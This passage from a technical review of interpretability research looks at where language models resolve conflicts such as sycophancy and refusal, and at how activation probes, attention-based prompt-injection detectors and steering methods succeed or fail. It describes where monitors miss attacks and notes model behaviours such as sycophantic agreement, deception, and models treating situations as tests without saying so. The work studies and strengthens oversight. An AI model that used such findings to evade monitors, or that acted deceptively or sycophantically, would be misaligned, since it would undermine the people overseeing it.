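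In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that this small mechanism, which seems to settle the conflict, does not generalise well. They reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia, but the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. One head in layer 27 strongly favoured the copied word, while support for the fact was spread over several others. Turning the second sentence into a question markedly lowered the copied word's logit, which suggests that much of the original effect came from repeating a sentence. The intervention on the two GPT-2 heads also failed for topics that were rare in the original data, where more than half of the examples concerned vehicles or computers.

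*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) offers the closest candidate for a single mechanism that resolves these conflicts. It instructs models either to follow a passage that contradicts a known fact or to rely on what they learned in training. In each model, the paper identifies a single direction in one layer that encodes which source the model follows, and changing the activation along it controls the choice. The paper found the direction in a fine-tuned model, but it also works in the base and instruction-tuned versions from the same family. Like the opinion heads, it therefore seems to exist before a model learns to act as an assistant.

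The direction could be an arbiter because it affects which source the model follows rather than favoring one particular answer. But it covers only one kind of conflict, in which the instruction specifies the source to follow. The direction may carry that instruction to later layers without comparing the two sources.

### What an arbiter would predict

If a single mechanism resolves these conflicts, shifting it should change refusals, sycophantic answers and obedience to the system prompt together. The results in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* go against this for the interventions it tested. The mechanism should also respond to which side is winning, not to the subject of the conflict. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss-20b, however, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes barely transferred from one category of instruction to another, even though every case was a conflict between a system prompt and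 a user.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares model activity during sycophantic and independent replies. Activity was stronger during independent replies at all four levels of the paper's map, and the paper concludes that sycophancy is not confined to a single high-level decision module. This evidence is only correlational, but it also suggests that the three kinds of conflict don't share one mechanism. Nobody has yet found a component or direction that resolves all three.

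Researchers have found a narrower overlap, in which some conflicts share particular attention heads. The same heads select correct answers, stated opinions and answers backed by persuasive arguments, and the heads Pandey identified respond to false statements with or without a user's opinion. Shared heads can cause several conflicts to be resolved at similar layers without determining the outcome of all of them. Refusal uses other components, which also differ by request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steering along different refusal directions changes whether the model mostly cites safety, its own limits or an unclear request.

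Researchers could test this directly by shifting the context direction in one model by the same amount in all three kinds of conflict and comparing the results with shifts in random directions. If the shift changed sycophantic answers but not refusals or obedience to the system prompt, the direction would control how much the model relies on claims in its prompt. If the shift changed all three in a consistent way without making the text incoherent, that would be the first good evidence for a general mechanism that resolves conflicts, and the direction's layer would be a sensible place to look for a depth at which all three are resolved.

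## What the depth findings imply for monitoring

A monitor that reads a model's activations can detect that a conflict exists, for instance that a request is harmful or that a web page contains an instruction. It can also try to predict which side will win. Most existing monitors detect conflicts, while most of the findings about depth concern which side wins.

Reading an earlier layer gives a monitor almost no extra time. Every layer runs before the model outputs its next word, so even a signal from the last layer is available before then. The choice of layer matters because different layers contain different information.

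### Comparing the middle layers with the output

If late layers override an earlier answer, a monitor could compare a middle layer with the output and raise an alarm when they differ. This might catch miscounted letters, where the last layers suppress a correct count, but it would miss much sycophancy. When a user states a wrong opinion, lens readings of Llama 3.1 8B show no strong preference for the correct answer at any layer, so the monitor would have no earlier correct answer to compare with the output. The made-up ten-layer network has the same problem, and a monitor there would have to detect the flag that layer 3 writes.

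Refusal suits this kind of monitor better, because harm and refusal have different directions:

alarm = strong harm signal in the middle layers + weak refusal signal near the output

The rule requires only that the model detects harm and answers anyway, as happened with some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied. This can happen without late layers overriding anything, so if the rule worked, it would not be evidence for the late-layer view. The rule would also need adapting for models that reason before they answer. Some of them open with "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so a monitor that checked only the next word would raise an alarm for requests that the model later declines.

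A probe that reads several layers at once could learn this rule from examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4:

score = constant + sum over layers of (that layer's weights × that layer's vector)

Suppose a probe reads a harm signal of 3 at a middle layer when a request is harmful, and a refusal signal of 4 at a late layer when the model refuses. If the probe gives the harm signal a weight of +1 and the refusal signal a weight of −1, a harmful request scores 3 when the model answers and −1 when it refuses. Training could favour such weights because a refusal contains no harmful content to flag. But the probe could also do well by detecting harm in many layers, so its success doesn't show that it compares the layers.

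### What attention reveals about injected instructions

If attention heads settle a conflict by choosing what to read, their attention weights should give a warning. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, used this idea to detect prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data contains an instruction. They found heads that attend from the final prompt token mainly to the developer's instruction when the data are clean, and shift towards the injected instruction when they are not. Their public code measures this for each head as

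focus score = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

The detector averages the score over a few selected heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. Hung and colleagues needed only 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injected command, to select the heads.

In Llama 3 8B, the default setting selects about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%). These gave an AUC of 0.986 on a standard set of injections, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. In the five models tested, most of the selected heads are in the first few layers or the middle ones. This fits the view that a few heads redirect the model before its late layers. But heads in the first few layers receive little information beyond the words themselves, so some of them may be responding to the injected command's phrasing.

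Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction. This is some evidence that the score reflects which instruction the model follows, but the comparison covers only a handful of attack types. The detector's task was to recognise an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the same five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the data an AI agent retrieves during tasks such as banking. The average AUC was 0.57, close to chance, compared with 0.97 on the simpler injections.

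Kawasaki and Lee point to the length and structure of the retrieved data. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the AUC compares AgentDojo prompts only with one another, and the clean ones are long too. The direction of the shift also changed, with 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B attending more to the user's instruction when an injection was present. Attention Tracker excludes these heads because it selects only those whose attention to the instruction drops.

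Their replacement, AttnDA, uses every head and allows either direction:

weight of a head ≈ (average focus with an injection − average focus without one) / (sum of the two variances)

AttnDA reached an AUC of 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, while Attention Tracker reached 0.62 with the same training data. After training on other datasets, AttnDA reached only 0.62 to 0.65. The AgentDojo figures come from 51 samples, and the interval around 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 1.

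Attention therefore seems to carry a warning, but a monitor has to learn which heads matter for each type of prompt. Research on sycophancy gives a reason to expect this. An argument placed before the answer options acts at the option tokens, while an opinion placed after them acts at the final token, so a detector that reads attention only from the final token detects the argument's influence late. *AlignSentinel* (2026) instead uses attention from the tokens of a tool's response to those of the user's prompt. It also separates instructions that conflict with the user's task from harmless ones, which is useful because an ordinary email may contain many legitimate instructions.

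Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on the last layer's activations at the final prompt token. When both were trained on AgentDojo, it detected injections there about as well as AttnDA (0.91). When the training and test data came from different datasets, its average AUC was 0.58, against 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that the last layer's activations contain more detail about particular prompts, such as keywords, which a classifier can mistake for a general sign of injection. They did not compare AttnDA with a probe in the middle layers, so the result favours attention only over the last layer's activations.

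### One layer or all of them

Two companies' results appear to disagree about whether a decision spread over many layers requires a monitor that reads many layers. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When the probe could use every layer, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, and probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

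*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that read a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite when instructed to classify the same prompts.

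Monitoring a single middle layer can work well because the running vector there carries what the earlier layers have added, however many of them contributed. Models can usually detect harm in a prompt by the middle layers, so one of these layers may be enough to identify harmful prompts. It may not be enough to predict whether the model will refuse if much of the refusal signal comes later.

The two tests also differ in ways unrelated to depth. Anthropic's probe is linear and runs on the reply as the model writes it, while Google's selected probe runs only on the prompt and first passes the activations through a small neural network. Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't compare against all-layer probes. Anthropic's probe improved with more layers, but that doesn't prove the model's decision is spread across them, since combining several noisy readings of one signal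 can be more accurate than using a single reading.

In the Gemini tests, how a probe combined tokens made a very large difference. Some prompts contained a harmful request hidden in a large amount of ordinary code, and the benign comparison prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens (linear) | 99.13% | 0.5% |
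| Learned weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |

A 100-token request makes up about one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging the scores almost erases its signal. Taking the highest score lets any of the 900,000 tokens raise a false alarm. Short windows require several suspicious tokens in a row to raise an alarm. The probes in the table differ in other respects too, but they all read the same layer, so a good choice of layer doesn't make up for a poor choice of token positions.

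Reading more layers adds very little computation while the model runs. For a 46-layer model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Training is a bigger obstacle. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Storing activations from every layer would take even more memory.

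### Watching the reply as well as the prompt

If a conflict can still change sides during generation, a monitor that stops at the end of the prompt will miss some outcomes. Anthropic's production system keeps running. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange while the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

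final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Training a probe to classify unfinished text is harder than training it to classify finished text. Two replies may share a harmless opening before one becomes harmful, yet each has only one label for the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to tokens where the probe already assigned a high probability of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm. Both changes reduced successful attacks.

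In about 198,000 attempts to break the production system, testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation, and the production system uses 3.5% of the previous one's computing power. It is less clear how much the production system reduced refusals. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% in an earlier study that the paper cites. But the paper's own comparison gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a two-stage version without probes.

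These results support judging a reply together with its prompt more directly than they support continuous monitoring. The previous system also monitored replies as the model wrote them, but it used a separate classifier that did not see the prompt. Replacing this setup with a single classifier that saw both prompt and reply cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues note that some attacks become detectable only once the model starts to respond.

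The Gemini probes are not given the current reply. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of conversations that became malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% of those conversations, so about half of the probe's misses were detectable from the text the probe was given. Kramár and colleagues call training probes on replies an important next step.

For many requests, a single check might be enough. Ri and colleagues could predict refusals well from the first token of the reasoning, and most of the later reasoning changed little. Continuous monitoring matters most for borderline requests, where the opening sentences can decide the outcome, and for models that begin to comply and then refuse.

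### How many alarms are false

A detector with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. The selected Gemini probe raised an alarm on 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and caught 91.42% of short attacks. The proportion of false alarms also depends on how common attacks are in real traffic, so the table gives results for three assumed shares of attacks, each for one million prompts.

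| Assumed attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 9,142 | 6,930 | 43% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 914 | 6,993 | 88% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 91 | 6,999 | 99% |

In the last row, the calculation is

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 6,999

share false = 6,999 / (6,999 + 91) ≈ 0.99

Catching all 100 attacks would barely change this share. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.7% to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. Because of this problem, Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds.

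They also found much higher false-alarm rates on benign prompts that resemble attacks. The rate was 6.71% for single questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened, and 11.48% for longer conversations. If 1% of the benign prompts in the last row were single security questions, they would produce about 670 false alarms, nearly a tenth of the total.

Both companies therefore use the probe to decide which cases to check further. In the Gemini tests, passing uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly lower error than using Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Per million exchanges, that means 55,000 were checked again and about 500 were refused, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of those the probe flagged. If only 100 of the million were harmful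 and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

A monitor that predicts whether the model will follow its instructions or a competing objective must detect even rarer events. It has to find the small share of harmful requests that the model answers, since the ones the model refuses are not failures.

This is also why a signal that survives training can cause false alarms. Pandey's retrained Mistral 7B agreed with wrong users 2% of the time instead of 28%, but probes could still read almost the same signal that a claim was false. Suppose a monitor treats that signal as a sign of sycophancy and flags 900 of every 1,000 wrong claims, regardless of how the model replies. About 252 of those 900 alarms would have been for sycophantic replies before the retraining, but only 18 would be afterwards. The probe still recognises false claims as accurately as before, but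 98% of its alarms now concern replies in which the model corrected the user.

Raising the threshold would not fix this, because the signal is equally strong whether the model corrects the user or agrees with them. The monitor needs a second signal, such as whether the reply agrees with the user, and developers need to remeasure the monitor's error rates after each round of training.

### When the text gives nothing away

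For harmful requests, a separate classifier can often judge correctly from the prompt and reply alone, without reading activations. Activations matter more when the text does not reveal the conflict. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a main reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted effort toward tools for immediate safety work. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that these changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

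Deception is the clearest case, because a deceptive reply may look exactly like an honest one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several probes for it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). One came from asking a model "Are you being deceptive?" and contrasting its activations for the answers "Yes" and "No". According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they used the resulting direction in the opposite of the expected way because that worked better. At run time, the probe scores every token of the reply and combines the scores, so it too keeps monitoring after the prompt.

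These probes performed very unevenly in the stress test. A version trained on role-play scored between 0.39 and 0.94 across the paper's tests, and the "Are you being deceptive?" version scored between 0 and 0.96. Choosing a different layer might help, but it would not fix a probe that had learned to recognise role-play or an answer word instead of deception.

Another approach is to monitor activations without deciding in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. A tool like this could in principle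 show that a model had registered a conflict nobody had built a probe for. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

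## What the depth findings imply for intervention

A monitor only needs a layer where it can read a signal, but a repair has to change the outcome. An experiment on stored facts gives a reason to test, before relying on it, the obvious plan of finding where the model settles a conflict and intervening there. The survey by Zhang and colleagues organises the whole field around this plan, with methods for locating a behaviour first and methods for steering it second.

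### Locating a fact did not show where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as which country the Autonomous University of Madrid is in. The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the answer, restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability recovered.

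They then edited each fact at one layer at a time with ROME, a method that slightly changes one MLP's output matrix to give the model a new answer. The new answers were false, which makes a successful edit easy to recognise. They scored each edit as

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

The traced location of a fact was a poor guide to where to edit it, because edits generally did not score higher at layers where tracing found more of the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

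ROME's average scores exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is between the last layer and the others, which makes the gain from tracing look smaller than it is. But tracing explained only about a fiftieth of even the 5.3% of variation that the choice of layer left unexplained. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was of little use even when the goal was to strengthen or erase the stored fact.

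Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what several others have contributed. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Tracing did help draw attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

### What a repair can still do after commitment

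A conflict adds a constraint that was absent from these edits. Once the model has committed to one side, restoring the other side's signal does not help, so a later intervention has to do something else, such as steer the output directly towards the right word.

The made-up ten-layer network illustrates the difference. Layer 3 writes the flag, layer 6 acts on it, and layer 9 doubles the result. The table gives the final logit difference after each of four possible repairs, where a positive number means the network answers correctly.

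| Repair | With the user's remark | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flag after layer 3 | +8 | +8 |
| Remove the flag after layer 6 | −4 | +8 |
| Add 3 to the difference after layer 6 | +2 | +14 |
| Add 3 to the difference after layer 9 | −1 | +11 |

Removing the flag in time affects only prompts that contain the remark, and the network then computes the correct answer. The pushes affect every prompt and require the researcher to already know the right answer. The earlier push succeeds here because layer 9 doubles it. In a real model, later layers could just as well shrink it, like the compensating components that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

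Intervening before commitment therefore lets later layers build a coherent reply around the change, but they may also dilute it. Intervening near the output is more direct, but it leaves few layers to adapt the rest of the computation, and a strong change can damage the text. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that a repeated harm signal restored fewer refusals when they added it after the middle layers, and that their stronger changes to the last layer damaged ordinary text. Earlier interventions can also damage text, as steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 produced repetitive loops in some settings.

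Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, provide more detail about distance. They used prompts in which a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and wanted the model to answer from the passage. The passages were deliberately false, so answering from them is right only if the model's job is to report what they say. They strengthened sparse-autoencoder features one at a time, recorded which other features became more active, and kept the features that many others activate.

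The most effective features were in layer 28 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 23 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 56% to 72% of the way through the models. The final method strengthens 8 to 15 features in that layer and the few before it, only at the last prompt token. On prompts where the models had ignored the passage, the share of answers that followed it rose from under 3% to between 51% and 79%. An earlier method that steers many more features reached 43% to 70%.

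The damage to other abilities was small. MMLU scores hardly changed, and scores on school maths problems fell by one to five points. When the passage agreed with the model's knowledge, accuracy stayed at 95% or above. Applying the same change at every token did more harm, and in one setting it cut Gemma's MMLU score from 69.6% to 60.1%.

In Gemma, the features most similar to the key feature in layer 28 had weaker effects the farther they were from that layer. Adding the key feature's own direction in earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28, so the decline is at least partly because the more distant features represent something slightly different. One feature in layer 24 seemed to depend on later layers for its effect. In the next layer, strengthening it lowered many heads' attention to the passage's answer, but just after layer 28 it mostly raised attention to that answer.

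### How much the choice of component matters

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used location to decide which parts of a model to retrain. They challenged models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and patched one attention head at a time to find those that promote an apology. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, about 4% of the heads had a notable effect. Two of the strongest were in layers 16 and 31, at relative depths of 0.40 and 0.78.

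They then trained only the 64 strongest heads, which hold 1.3% of the model's parameters, on dialogues in which the model keeps correct answers and revises wrong ones. The table compares this with other ways of training on similar dialogues. LoRA trains small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

| Part of Llama 2 13B trained | Correct answers kept after the challenge | Score on school maths |
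|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| Every weight | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 strongest heads | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads, average of five draws | 74.1% | not reported |
| LoRA across the network | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA in the strongest heads only | 86.2% | 36.9% |

Training only the selected heads clearly works better than training every weight. The latter also reduced Mistral 7B's score on a reasoning test from 65.8% to 8.2%. But training random heads achieved 81% of the selected heads' gain, and LoRA, which selects no heads, achieved 90%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the training dialogues, and keeping the change small seems to provide most of the protection for other abilities. Selecting the heads adds a further improvement.

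The repair also transferred poorly to other kinds of sycophancy. On survey questions where the user reveals a view, the share of answers matching that view fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. This fits the later finding that sycophantic responses to a user who only expresses doubt and to one who states an opinion depend on partly different attention heads.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares components under the same kind of challenge, but steers the model instead of retraining it. In Gemma 3 4B, probes for sycophancy were 99.6% accurate on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on MLP outputs at around layer 10. The paper uses the probes' directions to steer each component away from sycophancy and counts how often the models abandon a correct answer.

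| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, probe directions | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The MLP probes detected sycophancy almost perfectly, but steering along their directions worked no better than steering along random ones. Steering middle-layer heads worked best and barely changed the models' accuracy before the challenge, but random directions in the heads still produced a third of the improvement in Llama. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 160 questions, of which the models first answered roughly half correctly, so this third amounts to fewer than ten answers.

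The interventions also differed in how much of the network they covered. The head intervention steered many heads together, while the main tests of the other components steered individual layers. But covering more layers did not make MLP steering effective. Steering four MLP layers together lowered Llama's accuracy before the challenge from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering heads had a smaller advantage on other questions. On MMLU, asking Llama to be truthful worked as well as steering its heads, with the rate falling from 63.9% to 58.3% and 58.8% respectively.

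The choice of heads mattered far more in two other repairs. The correction that Sun and colleagues trained for answer-selecting heads did almost nothing on random heads in the same layers, and Zeng and colleagues' edit to the heads that favour the user failed when they applied it to all the other heads. One possible reason is that retraining 64 whole heads leaves enough freedom to build a new route to the right answer almost anywhere, while a narrow correction has to act on a route the model already uses.

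In contrast to these results for heads, Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and one can write it as a sum of separate parts:

matrix = s₁ × (output direction 1) × (input direction 1) + s₂ × (output direction 2) × (input direction 2) + …

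where s₁ is the largest stretch. Shrinking the dominant part of that one matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. As a causal check, strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B, where the surgery failed. The spread of stretches in its weights had predicted this in advance.

Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, finds that shrinking the matrix too much harms other abilities, and calculates a safe limit from the weights alone. In Gemma 4 E2B, shrinking the matrix reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

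This appears to contradict the patching experiments in which MLPs had no measurable effect on how Llama 3.1 8B responds to group pressure. But a change to a weight matrix acts at every token, including those that attention heads later attend to, so it could work by altering the information those heads retrieve. Like ROME's edits, the change may succeed somewhere other than where the model normally handles the conflict.

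### Strengthening an instruction in every layer

Sometimes a repair needs the position of an instruction in the prompt and no layer at all. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant to the attention scores of all instruction tokens, in every head and layer. This multiplies those tokens' weights by a factor M before the head rescales its weights to sum to one:

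new share of attention = M × old share / (M × old share + 1 − old share)

If an instruction receives 10% of a head's attention, a boost of M = 5 would raise its share to 36%, and M = 19 would raise it to 68%. In the paper's simplified model, m instruction rules compete with k rules from the rest of the prompt, and the boost means the competing rules must be stronger by a factor of (m × M + k) / (m + k). With one instruction rule, three competing rules and M = 5, the competing rules would have to be twice as strong.

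In Llama 3 8B, the boost raised success at answering in a given emotional tone from 69.3% with the instruction alone to 88.0%, and at adopting an AI persona from 86.0% to 92.5%. It did not help with factual questions (62.5% with and without it) or with avoiding toxic text (64.0% without it and 62.0% with it). In most of these tasks the user's question does not conflict with the instruction, so the gains show that the model followed instructions better, but not necessarily that it resolved conflicts better.

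Guardieiro and colleagues also used a language model to rate each reply's fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. In their example of a strong boost, fluency fell from 2 to 1, but the reply still addressed the question. An alternative method, SpotLight, keeps the instruction's share of attention above a set minimum. At high strength, it led the model to write at length about being sad when a user had asked it to define art.

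Steering vectors in layers 13 to 18 had the opposite weakness, since stronger steering made the text repetitive or incoherent. Without any instruction or steering, the model avoided toxic text only 5% of the time. Steering with a random vector, as a control, raised this to 31%, more than the 21% from a vector built from the difference of averages. A measure of success can therefore improve simply because an intervention disrupts what the model would otherwise have written.

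### When less sycophancy means worse answers

That problem may affect one of the largest reported reductions in sycophancy. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five models 285 four-option questions from MMLU. Each question appeared three times, with experts endorsing a different wrong option each time. For answers that followed the experts, the researchers found the five tokens that contributed most, replaced them with blanks, and calculated

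steering vector = average of (final token's vector with the full prompt − its vector with the five tokens blanked)

Adding this vector cut sycophancy in Llama 3 8B from 96.1% to 25.1%. Of the five layers tested between 12 and 28, layers 24 and 28 worked best, which the paper cites as further evidence that sycophancy is concentrated in late layers.

But 25% is also the rate that guessing would produce. Because every wrong option receives an endorsement once, a model that ignores the experts completely would have

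sycophancy rate = (1 − accuracy) / 3

A model with 65% accuracy would score about 12%, and one that guesses or always picks the same letter would score about 25%. For four of the five models, the best result was between 24.3% and 25.3%, although they started anywhere from 34% to 96%.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret this convergence as a shared state in which the models stop deferring to authority, but the models could equally have stopped answering the question. The measurements can't distinguish the two, because the researchers report neither accuracy after steering nor a comparison with random vectors, and they chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate. A model that sometimes followed the experts and was otherwise accurate could also score 25%. The vector's sign adds to the doubt. The vector is defined to point towards the influence of the most important tokens,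 which are often the experts' claims, so subtracting it should reduce sycophancy, but the method adds it.

Selecting a layer this way favours any layer where a large push can disrupt the answer, which is easy close to the output. The preference for layers 24 and 28 is therefore weak evidence about where sycophancy arises.

Good accuracy on the test prompts would not show that a repair will last. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* suggests that training could be fragile if it lowers sycophancy but leaves intact the model's internal signal that a claim is false, because a new prompt may restore the path from the user's claim to the answer and make the model agree again.
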